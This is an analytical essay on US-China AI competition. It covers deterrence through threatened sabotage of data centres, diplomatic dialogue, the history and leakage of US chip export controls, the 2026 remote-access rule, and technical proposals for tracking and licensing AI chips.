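Some Americans outside government are already considering attacks on rival AI projects. Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to reaching AGI first, the United States should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres involved. Stokes recognises that such strikes could escalate.

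Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington on 24 September 2026. They set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The dialogue covers AI in general. Trump wants American documents to say "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes AI sound fake, so the title doesn't mean that either government accepts the theory behind MAIM. The quoted terms set no limit on what either country may build.

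Xi and Trump spoke about AI differently. Xi said that it should remain "always under human control" and asked the two countries to draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other. Two days earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that he also said at the time of the summit that he wasn't going to put on the brakes.

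US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in charge. Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted before the leaders met again in Shenzhen later that month.

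These are sensible steps for governments that worry about accidents and misunderstandings. They don't show that either government expects the other to try to dominate it, or is trying to deter such an attempt. Public statements would probably leave out any plans for sabotage, though, and intelligence agencies may be more worried than their leaders. Hendrycks and Khoja expect analysts in both countries to understand the stakes, and say that military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's data centres.

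### What could states do instead?

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", based on a different forecast in which superintelligence comes through a thousand small steps and reaches some fields long before others. Many of the advantages would take years to become useful, because people would still have to test discoveries and manufacture products, so no single moment would give one country control over the other. Mazarr thinks the more likely dangers are terrorists with an AI-designed pathogen or models that cause harm by themselves, and bombing another great power's data centres would do nothing about either.

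Under this proposal, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would improve its intelligence on the other's progress and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Each would also make its AI industry harder to attack and its society better at withstanding AI-enabled crime, sabotage and disease. Mazarr admits that promises alone wouldn't remove much suspicion, because the two countries trust each other too little.

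Protection reduces *p*, the chance that an attack works. With *L* at 100 and *C* at 5, an attack isn't worthwhile if *p* is below 5%. But protection would also remove any fear of attack that was holding the racing state back. Mazarr's plan is attractive if war is the greater danger and progress stays gradual. If an intelligence recursion could suddenly make one state dominant, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, the plan would leave other states with no good way to stop the recursion.

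Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders, not to win the race or slow it down.

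In the two calculations, good defences against AI-enabled weapons would reduce *L*, the loss from being behind. If *L* fell from 100 to 40, an attack with a 30% chance of working would be worthwhile only if the chance of domination exceeded 42%, instead of 17%. The prize for winning would presumably shrink too. If it also fell to 40, the extra punishment needed to stop the racing state would drop from 233 to 93. Such defences would make both war and racing less attractive, unlike fortifying data centres. But they would have to work against weapons that a much more capable AI has yet to invent, which may not be possible if superintelligence is as powerful as *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes.

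Negotiated limits make stopping more rewarding. If a verified halt by both sides were worth 40 to the racing state instead of nothing, the punishment needed to deter it would fall from 233 to 100. If the halt were worth 70, no punishment would be needed. Abecassis suggests combining threats with inducements such as a share in the benefits of AI.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is already the rational choice for each country. In the simple race model, that is true only if the expected harm from a catastrophe outweighs the value of winning and each country trusts the other to hold back. Better information about the risks could help meet the first condition, but trust depends on each country being able to check that the other is holding back.

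Delaney thinks that if China were alarmed enough to attack American AI projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own. The United States could make a deal easier to accept at home by presenting a slowdown as a response to its own safety concerns. It could also try to make a promise of good behaviour binding by training its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without the same safeguard. Delaney doubts Washington would accept that constraint. Wildeford and Delaney's more basic objection is that limits would lock in the current balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic.

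Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat of sabotage as the route to an agreement, since states won't hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) suggests a gentler start, building on the November 2024 agreement in which the American and Chinese leaders affirmed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The two governments reached that agreement and the one in September 2026 without publicly threatening each other's data centres. But neither agreement required a government to let in inspectors or give up an AI project it wanted.

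## How much does restricting chip sales hold a rival back?

A state that fears a rival's AI can also limit how many AI chips the rival can buy, years before there is a project to sabotage. The United States has tried this with China since October 2022. Hendrycks and colleagues are more concerned with rogue actors, but they make much the same case for controlling chips as American officials make about China.

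The case for restricting chip sales starts from the fact that AI models improve fairly predictably as developers use more compute, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests. That figure somewhat overstates the importance of compute, because newer models have also had better algorithms, and a correlation can't separate the two effects. Company budgets are better evidence, since the leading developers spend far more on compute than on researchers or data.

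Chips are also easier to withhold than ideas because a few companies control their supply. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Three companies make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Every stage of production uses American technology, and the US government claims authority on that basis even over chips that never enter the United States.

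### Are chips like enriched uranium?

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Both are physical goods that take large, rare factories to make, and having more of either lets a state build something more dangerous.

A state has to possess uranium to make a bomb, but an AI developer can rent chips in another country over the internet. The amount of uranium a bomb needs depends on physics, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one. No such figure exists for AI, and the compute needed for any given ability falls as algorithms improve. A chip limit that keeps a rival from training a certain model this year may not do so in two years.

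Highly enriched uranium has few civilian buyers, but banks, hospitals and search companies all want AI chips, so inspectors would have to track millions of them. Controls work better on chips in one respect. Enriched uranium stays usable for longer than anyone will need it, but newer chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years, so smugglers have to keep bringing in new ones.

The comparison is weakest for terrorist groups, which Hendrycks and colleagues most want to stop. Chip controls can slow a great power that wants to train its own models, but they do little about a terrorist group that has downloaded someone else's, because a finished model may run on a single server.

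### How the American thresholds work

US rules are based on a score called Total Processing Performance, or TPP, which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It does roughly twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same score, so a company can't lower the score by choosing a different kind of arithmetic.

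| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | about 5,000 |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 |
| H20 | 148 | about 2,400 |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 |

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the October 2022 rule covered chips at least as capable as the A100, which had come out two years earlier. A chip was covered if it reached a performance score of 4,800 and had fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for China with the same arithmetic speed but slower links.

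In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped its test for links between chips, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also began to count TPP per square millimetre, to stop companies from avoiding the limit by wiring together many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's TPP but faster memory.

TPP doesn't measure memory speed, which often matters more than arithmetic speed when a chip runs a trained model. The chip has to read the model's weights from memory again and again as it generates an answer. The H20's memory made it rather good for serving customers, even though it was a poor chip for training.

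### Four years of changing rules

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere. Most countries would each have been limited to 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, up to 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) inferred that one aim was to keep the training of the largest models in the United States and countries it trusted. In May, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. It did not formally replace the rule until November 2026. In the meantime, Chinese companies rented chips in Southeast Asia, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*.

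The policy on the H20 was reversed even faster. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which amounted to a ban. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

In December 2025 Trump went much further and allowed sales of the H200 in return for a 25% share. The H200 scores more than three times the 2022 threshold and nearly seven times as much as the H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for chips scoring under 21,000 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

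Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the US approved about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Tencent was allowed to buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, though the Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies. The Council on Foreign Relations had warned that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

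Few of the approved chips may have reached China. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that the disclosed records mark approved orders as "not shipped", and Nvidia says it has stopped sending H200s to China. The Chinese government is partly responsible.

### How much compute does China have?

Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, each being the amount of work one H100 chip can do. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that China would have 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year and 8.8 million a year later, if existing trends continued. A Korean news report gives these totals (정 (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*). Mint quotes the think tank's shares for rented and smuggled chips. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reports its estimate that about 65% of China's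 compute runs on American designs. The other two rows are calculated by subtraction and are rougher.

| Source of China's compute, 2026 | Share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 24% | 1.1 million |
| Smuggled | 22% | 1.0 million |
| American designs bought legally | about 19% | 0.9 million |
| Mostly home-made | about 35% | 1.6 million |

If these figures are right, China gets almost half of its compute in ways the controls were supposed to prevent or had failed to cover.

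Other estimates differ considerably. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China rents about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of its total, which implies a total of about 6 million. In April the same newsletter had put the rented share at more than a third. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, about a third of what China had then. All smuggling estimates depend on indictments, trade records and guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected.

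Estimates of the American lead vary just as widely. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, or about three to one. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives sixteen to one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, gives about six to one if current policy continues. The estimates differ partly because of what they count, since including rented chips makes China look stronger than counting only those in its own data centres. It is widely agreed that the United States is well ahead.

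How the chips are grouped also matters, because a developer can't train a large model on chips scattered among fifty small companies. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of the compute China could use for frontier training, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. It also reports an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that four Chinese laboratories used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. Those chips are newer than the H200, and Chinese companies can get them only by renting or smuggling.

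### Can Huawei make up the difference?

Huawei designs China's most powerful AI chips, called Ascend, and the state-backed foundry SMIC manufactures them. Huawei plans to make around 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* in the Hindustan Times. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best. On that basis, 750,000 Ascends have the computing power of 94,000 to 150,000 top Nvidia chips. The Institute for Progress gets a similar range, 62,000 to 160,000, against American production of about 6.9 million. Huawei therefore makes roughly 1 to 2% as much compute as the United States.

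SMIC can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so it prints fine circuits with older ones by going over the same layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. Its capacity is limited and growing slowly, and it still can't make the most advanced chips.

Memory may be the tighter limit. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed right beside it. The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024. The Chinese company CXMT has started making HBM3, which South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that share could fall to around 1% by 2028, as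 Nvidia's output grows much faster.

China has plenty of electricity, so Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting very large numbers of them. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing but only about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, based these estimates partly on satellite images and expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

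Two projections for Chinese-made chips are consistent with this because they describe shares of the chips China obtains, not the total. The bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing has drafted a plan for a national network of data centres by 2028 in which 80% of the chips would be made in China. If China could get no foreign chips, the Chinese-made share would rise to 100% even though the country would have less compute.

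DeepSeek's next flagship model, V5, may be the best test of Huawei's Ascend chips. People familiar with the company's work say it is training V5 on them. If V5 is nearly as good as the best American models, then the chips are good enough for the hardest kind of training, and China's only problem is making enough of them.

### What have the controls achieved?

Chinese companies are short of chips. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba say that research and new releases have repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lack computing capacity. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July 2026, soon after releasing its Kimi K3 model. In November, DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read, to free chips for training. Tencent's president told analysts that updates to its models would come later.

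The November 2026 rule on rented chips is adding to the shortage. One person familiar with Moonshot's operations thinks losing all overseas compute could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. People in the industry have some reason to sound worried because they want the rule repealed, but this prediction matches the shortage's effects so far.

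The best Chinese models nevertheless trail American ones by only about six months. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese compute but argues that developers have adapted, for instance by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and so gains from stricter rules, says they keep up by exploiting loopholes in the controls and training on the answers of American models. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that the six-month lag is a poor measure of what watertight controls would do.

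Some arithmetic helps here. On the Institute for Progress's figures, China's compute grows from 4.6 to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in a year, so it doubles about every 13 months. If a rule removes a share *s* of that compute and the rest keeps growing at the same rate, China reaches any given level later by

13 × log₂(1/(1 − *s*)) months

| What China loses | Share of compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
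| Rented chips | 24% | 5 months |
| Rented and smuggled chips | 46% | 12 months |
| All American-designed chips | 65% | 20 months |

The delays are short because compute is growing so fast. Even losing two-thirds of its compute would set China back by less than two years. In ChinaTalk's more detailed model, which counts only large clusters, the rule on rented chips would also delay China by about half a year. The delay in what Chinese models can do is probably smaller than these delays in compute, because following a leader takes less work than leading.

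The value of a delay that size depends on when powerful AI arrives, which the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* calls the fundamental question. If AI transforms economies and armies within two or three years, the controls could keep China from using it on a large scale when that matters most. If it takes a decade, China will probably have built its own chip industry by then, and the United States will have lost the sales. A year's delay could also matter a lot if an intelligence recursion began soon.

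### Do the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that China should stay dependent on American technology, and that cutting it off only encourages it to build its own. We can gauge how much this objection matters from Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030, which give the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms.

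| | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If American policy doesn't affect how fast Chinese factories improve, strict controls are better for the United States in both columns. But if strict controls make Chinese output grow quickly and looser ones would have kept it slow, the ratio is 5 to 1 under either policy, and American companies lose their Chinese customers under strict controls without any improvement in the ratio.

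The evidence mostly contradicts Huang. Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before October 2022 and did not ease off when Washington offered better ones. Rui Ma, who runs the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks reduced access could make Chinese technology companies take chip development more seriously, but that China is too far behind for quick results. The controls on manufacturing equipment also directly hinder rapid growth in Chinese chipmaking, and may matter more in the long run than any limit on the chips themselves.

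Confident predictions that restrictions will cripple a rival also deserve some distrust. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which draws lessons from the Cold War controls on technology sales to the Soviet bloc, reports that commentators called the first Trump administration's sanctions on Huawei a "lethal blow". Huawei took a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier.

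### How has Beijing responded?

China has restricted its own purchases. In 2025 officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed it again, and Beijing has since in effect blocked imports of the H200 so that companies use Chinese chips instead. Many H200s are reportedly in Hong Kong, and officials could let them in if the shortage gets worse. The Chinese government mostly didn't want the approval of nearly 900,000 chips, which American critics saw as a gift to China.

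Beijing has also used its control of minerals. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, notes that China controls many of the raw materials needed for chipmaking. In 2023 China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. In April 2025 it extended its export controls to several rare earth elements, which are used in magnets for cars, missiles and much factory equipment.

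China's use of rare earths as leverage worked quite well. When the Trump administration allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over magnets. That October, China announced much wider controls on rare earths. After Trump met Xi in South Korea, China suspended those controls for a year, and Washington suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to keep the United States from committing fully to strict controls.

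### Does denying chips make an attack more likely?

Chip controls might undermine the deterrence they are supposed to support. A state that can't get enough chips to keep up has one fewer way to avoid domination, which makes attacking its rival's data centres more attractive. Lawfare calls it debatable whether Xi and other Chinese leaders think human-level AI is close, but lists American progress and continued export controls among the pressures on their thinking.

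The attacker's calculation from the previous section shows how this could happen. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of working and would bring the attacker an expected loss of 5, while being dominated would be a loss of 100. If Beijing could buy all the chips it wanted, it might put the chance of American domination at 10%. An attack would then prevent an expected loss of 3, which is less than the 5 it would bring. If strict controls raised the chance to 25%, an attack would prevent an expected loss of 7.5, and Beijing would have a reason to strike. The controls also leave China with fewer data centres for the United States to hit in return, which may make retaliation look slightly less damaging.

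Supporters of strict controls reply that a bigger lead would let the United States slow down. Rhodium Group describes this as the position of Anthropic and many who want to be tough on China. They argue that if a recursion is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, American companies can accept one only if China is held back too. A slower American programme would lower the chance of American domination and remove a rival's reason to attack.

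That reply depends on the United States slowing down, and Trump has said he won't slow down. Anthropic itself writes that stricter rules might "lock in a 12-24 month lead", which is unlikely to reassure a Chinese planner.

A stronger reply is that China has responded to four years of controls with mineral bans, smuggling, rented chips and a larger chip industry, but with no publicly known attack on an American AI project. A government that believed its survival depended on American chips probably would not have turned away the H200. But the controls have leaked so much that China never fell far behind. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the American lead in compute to twelve to one in 2027, and nobody has seen how Beijing would behave under such a gap.

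## Can chips be tracked and controlled after they are sold?

American export controls have mostly applied when a company ships a chip. The Institute for Progress estimates that almost half of China's compute gets past these controls later, because smugglers divert the chips or Chinese companies rent them abroad. A government has to know where chips are to stop smuggling, but a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, which the government has to know to stop rentals.

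### How do the chips get through?

Smugglers often buy through a shell company in a country that American controls don't cover, then send the chips on. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal that moved more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged the co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers, and two other people associated with the company. The prosecutors allege a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, including servers containing Nvidia chips, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

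Inspections can also fail. In a smuggling case still in court, prosecutors say an American officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia in December 2025 to check a company's Nvidia servers. According to Mint's account of the indictment, the officer instead saw dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. Prosecutors say the company had sent at least $510 million of servers to China.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing, has attracted more attention, but investigators have published less about it. US authorities began investigating it in 2024 over possible export violations and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to a government statement reported in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Buying the chips was legal because companies in Singapore didn't need a licence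 until November 2026. Sending them on to China would have been illegal, and the Justice Department was still investigating in December whether Megaspeed had done so.

In November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. This judgement about risk does not establish that any of the seven smuggled anything.

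US officials reportedly suspect a former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence. The US attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had not concluded whether the executive was a spy, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026).

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He placed the smuggling far down the supply chain and said that Nvidia had not found proof against Megaspeed (The Korea Times 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). Lawmakers said that Nvidia's general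 counsel had contradicted him in closed testimony the day before (KIOS 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*). In his written testimony, Huang denied that Nvidia sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, but conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

### What does the November 2026 rule require?

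Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent American chips abroad. The Commerce Department had advised that selling computing time wasn't an export, because the customer received no chip, software or technology. It changed that position in an interim rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November.

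A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, the export rules' score for chip speed. Since an H100 scores about 15,800, the limit is

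12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

or roughly 750, the figure that The Vanguard USA (2026) repeats from TechCrunch. Running 750 chips takes about 1.5 megawatts, far less than a frontier training site uses.

A Chinese company could try to stay under the limit by renting from many data centres at once. The rule partly prevents this by counting data centres that share work as a single data centre. To replace the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that China rents, its companies would need about 1,500 separate rentals of 750 chips, each too small to train a frontier model by itself.

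The rule also reaches chips that are already abroad. A data centre that was serving such customers before the rule came out must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. Officials will consider each application separately.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media companies show their users, don't need a licence. The customer has to use the compute only for that purpose, and a company relying on the exemption has to file with the bureau. Officials may find it hard to check how the compute is used, because the same chips could recommend videos at some times and train a language model at others. Alibaba and ByteDance, which rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, run recommender systems and train language models.

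Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also now need a licence, because the department thinks smugglers are more likely to send chips through those countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports of what they shipped and where. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

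Another part of the rule makes it harder for unapproved chip designers to use foreign foundries. This addresses a leak at an earlier stage, when chips are manufactured. Huawei allegedly used front companies to buy more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

A day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of the data centre company Damac, which provides infrastructure to Alibaba, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal, Mint reports. Some operators are looking for American customers instead. But people in the industry expect some small companies with only Chinese customers to stop operating openly and smuggle their chips into China, so the rule could increase smuggling.

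Enforcement depends partly on suppliers, who must keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers and treat the data centre's refusal to provide those records as a warning sign. It also depends on export-control officers stationed at American embassies. Last year there were eight worldwide, including one for Southeast Asia. The number should reach 20 by the end of 2026, and could reach 65 a year later if Congress approves the money.

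A court might also strike down part of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate rented computing. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when the bureau went ahead with the rule.

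### How does location verification work?

Location verification lets someone outside a data centre check roughly where a chip is. GPS doesn't work well for this because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls. The leading proposal is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

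1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The signature shows which chip is answering, and the fresh number stops anyone from replaying an old answer.
3. The landmark measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.
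4. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres from the landmark.

A chip's owner can delay its reply to make it look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster to make it look nearer. If a company said its chips were in Singapore but had moved them to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, a landmark in Singapore would have to wait at least 26 milliseconds for an answer. An ordinary computer in Singapore couldn't answer in the chip's place because it wouldn't have the secret key. It would have to forward each number to Shenzhen and wait for the reply.

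Fibre cables rarely run straight, and equipment along the way adds delay, so a chip that is where its owner says it is, 150 kilometres away, might also take 4 milliseconds to respond. Regulators would therefore need landmarks fairly near the data centres they check, particularly close to borders. A 400-kilometre radius around Hanoi includes the Chinese city of Nanning. Cutting the limit to 2 milliseconds would exclude Nanning but cause more false alarms in Vietnam.

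The most direct way to cheat is to extract the key from a chip and put it into another machine near the landmark. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might be able to do this. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its behavior, and their method picked out the right chip up to 100% of the time in small tests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that even a weaker, software-based check would deter large projects, because they would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

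A smuggler could also disconnect the chips. The landmark then gets no answer, which is suspicious but doesn't show where the chips went. Someone has to visit the site, and by then the chips may have been training a Chinese model for weeks.

In *Tracking AI Chips*, researchers at Georgetown University's CSET judge that this kind of system, supported by physical inspections, is the most robust option. It would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, at an expense they call feasible but not trivial. But they think its shortcomings have received too little attention. They want one body to keep track of where each chip should be, even after several resales, and a certified third party to run the servers, so that chip companies aren't checking their own customers.

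Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could show which country its chips were in. The feature is optional, so it can help owners find stolen equipment but won't catch smugglers, who can leave it off. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. The company has opposed a legal requirement to verify locations. Yet according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

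US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments that they suspected smugglers would divert, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. The devices can help build a criminal case, but this method misses shipments that investigators don't suspect.

### What other controls could a chip carry?

Remote attestation lets someone check from a distance that nobody has altered a chip's software. When the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of the code that controls it and signs the fingerprint with its built-in key. A computer elsewhere compares the fingerprint with the manufacturer's list of approved versions. Nvidia has offered this since the H100, mainly so that cloud customers can trust a machine they don't own. A regulator could use it to confirm that the program answering location checks was genuine. It doesn't reveal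 what the chip is used for, and it fails if someone extracts the key or finds a flaw in the approved code.

Periodic licences go further by letting a chip work only for a fixed time, after which it slows down or stops unless it receives a new authorisation. Nvidia already sells some software this way, but selling chips that expire would break its public promise of "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A chip smuggled at a random moment keeps working for half the licence period on average, so shorter licences limit smuggled use more. But they also cut off honest customers sooner if the renewal service fails. The table assumes that renewals are spread evenly over time.

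| Length of licence | Average time a smuggled chip keeps working | Chips that stop during a three-day outage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 43% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 10% |
| 1 year | 6 months | under 1% |

A short licence makes smuggling nearly pointless but also makes every customer depend on the renewal service. A determined owner might remove the licence check. In 2021 Nvidia tried to limit how fast some of its gaming chips could mine cryptocurrency. It accidentally released software that lifted the limit on one type of chip, and within about a year miners had found a way round the limits on the rest.

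Networking limits would let a chip exchange data at full speed only with an approved group of other chips, so that nobody could join thousands of smuggled chips into one training cluster. Nvidia's H800 had a cruder limit, slower links between chips, but DeepSeek still trained a strong model on about 2,000 of them by adapting its methods. A strict list of approved chips would be harder to get round, but Nvidia would have to build it in, and legitimate customers would need permission each time they rearranged a data centre.

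Tamper seals show whether someone has opened a device. Some security hardware also erases its secret keys when opened, which would protect the keys that location checks rely on. Such protection has to be part of the chip's own package to be much use, because labels on the outside are unreliable, as the dummy servers in the smuggling indictment show.

### Where do the chip-tracking bills stand?

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require companies that export advanced chips to use a mechanism for checking where the chips are and to report signs of diversion. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. The mechanism could be a signal from the chip or on-site audits. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman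 (2026) objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" inspections, which need not be a surprise, so a company could arrange for the right equipment to be there when the inspector comes.

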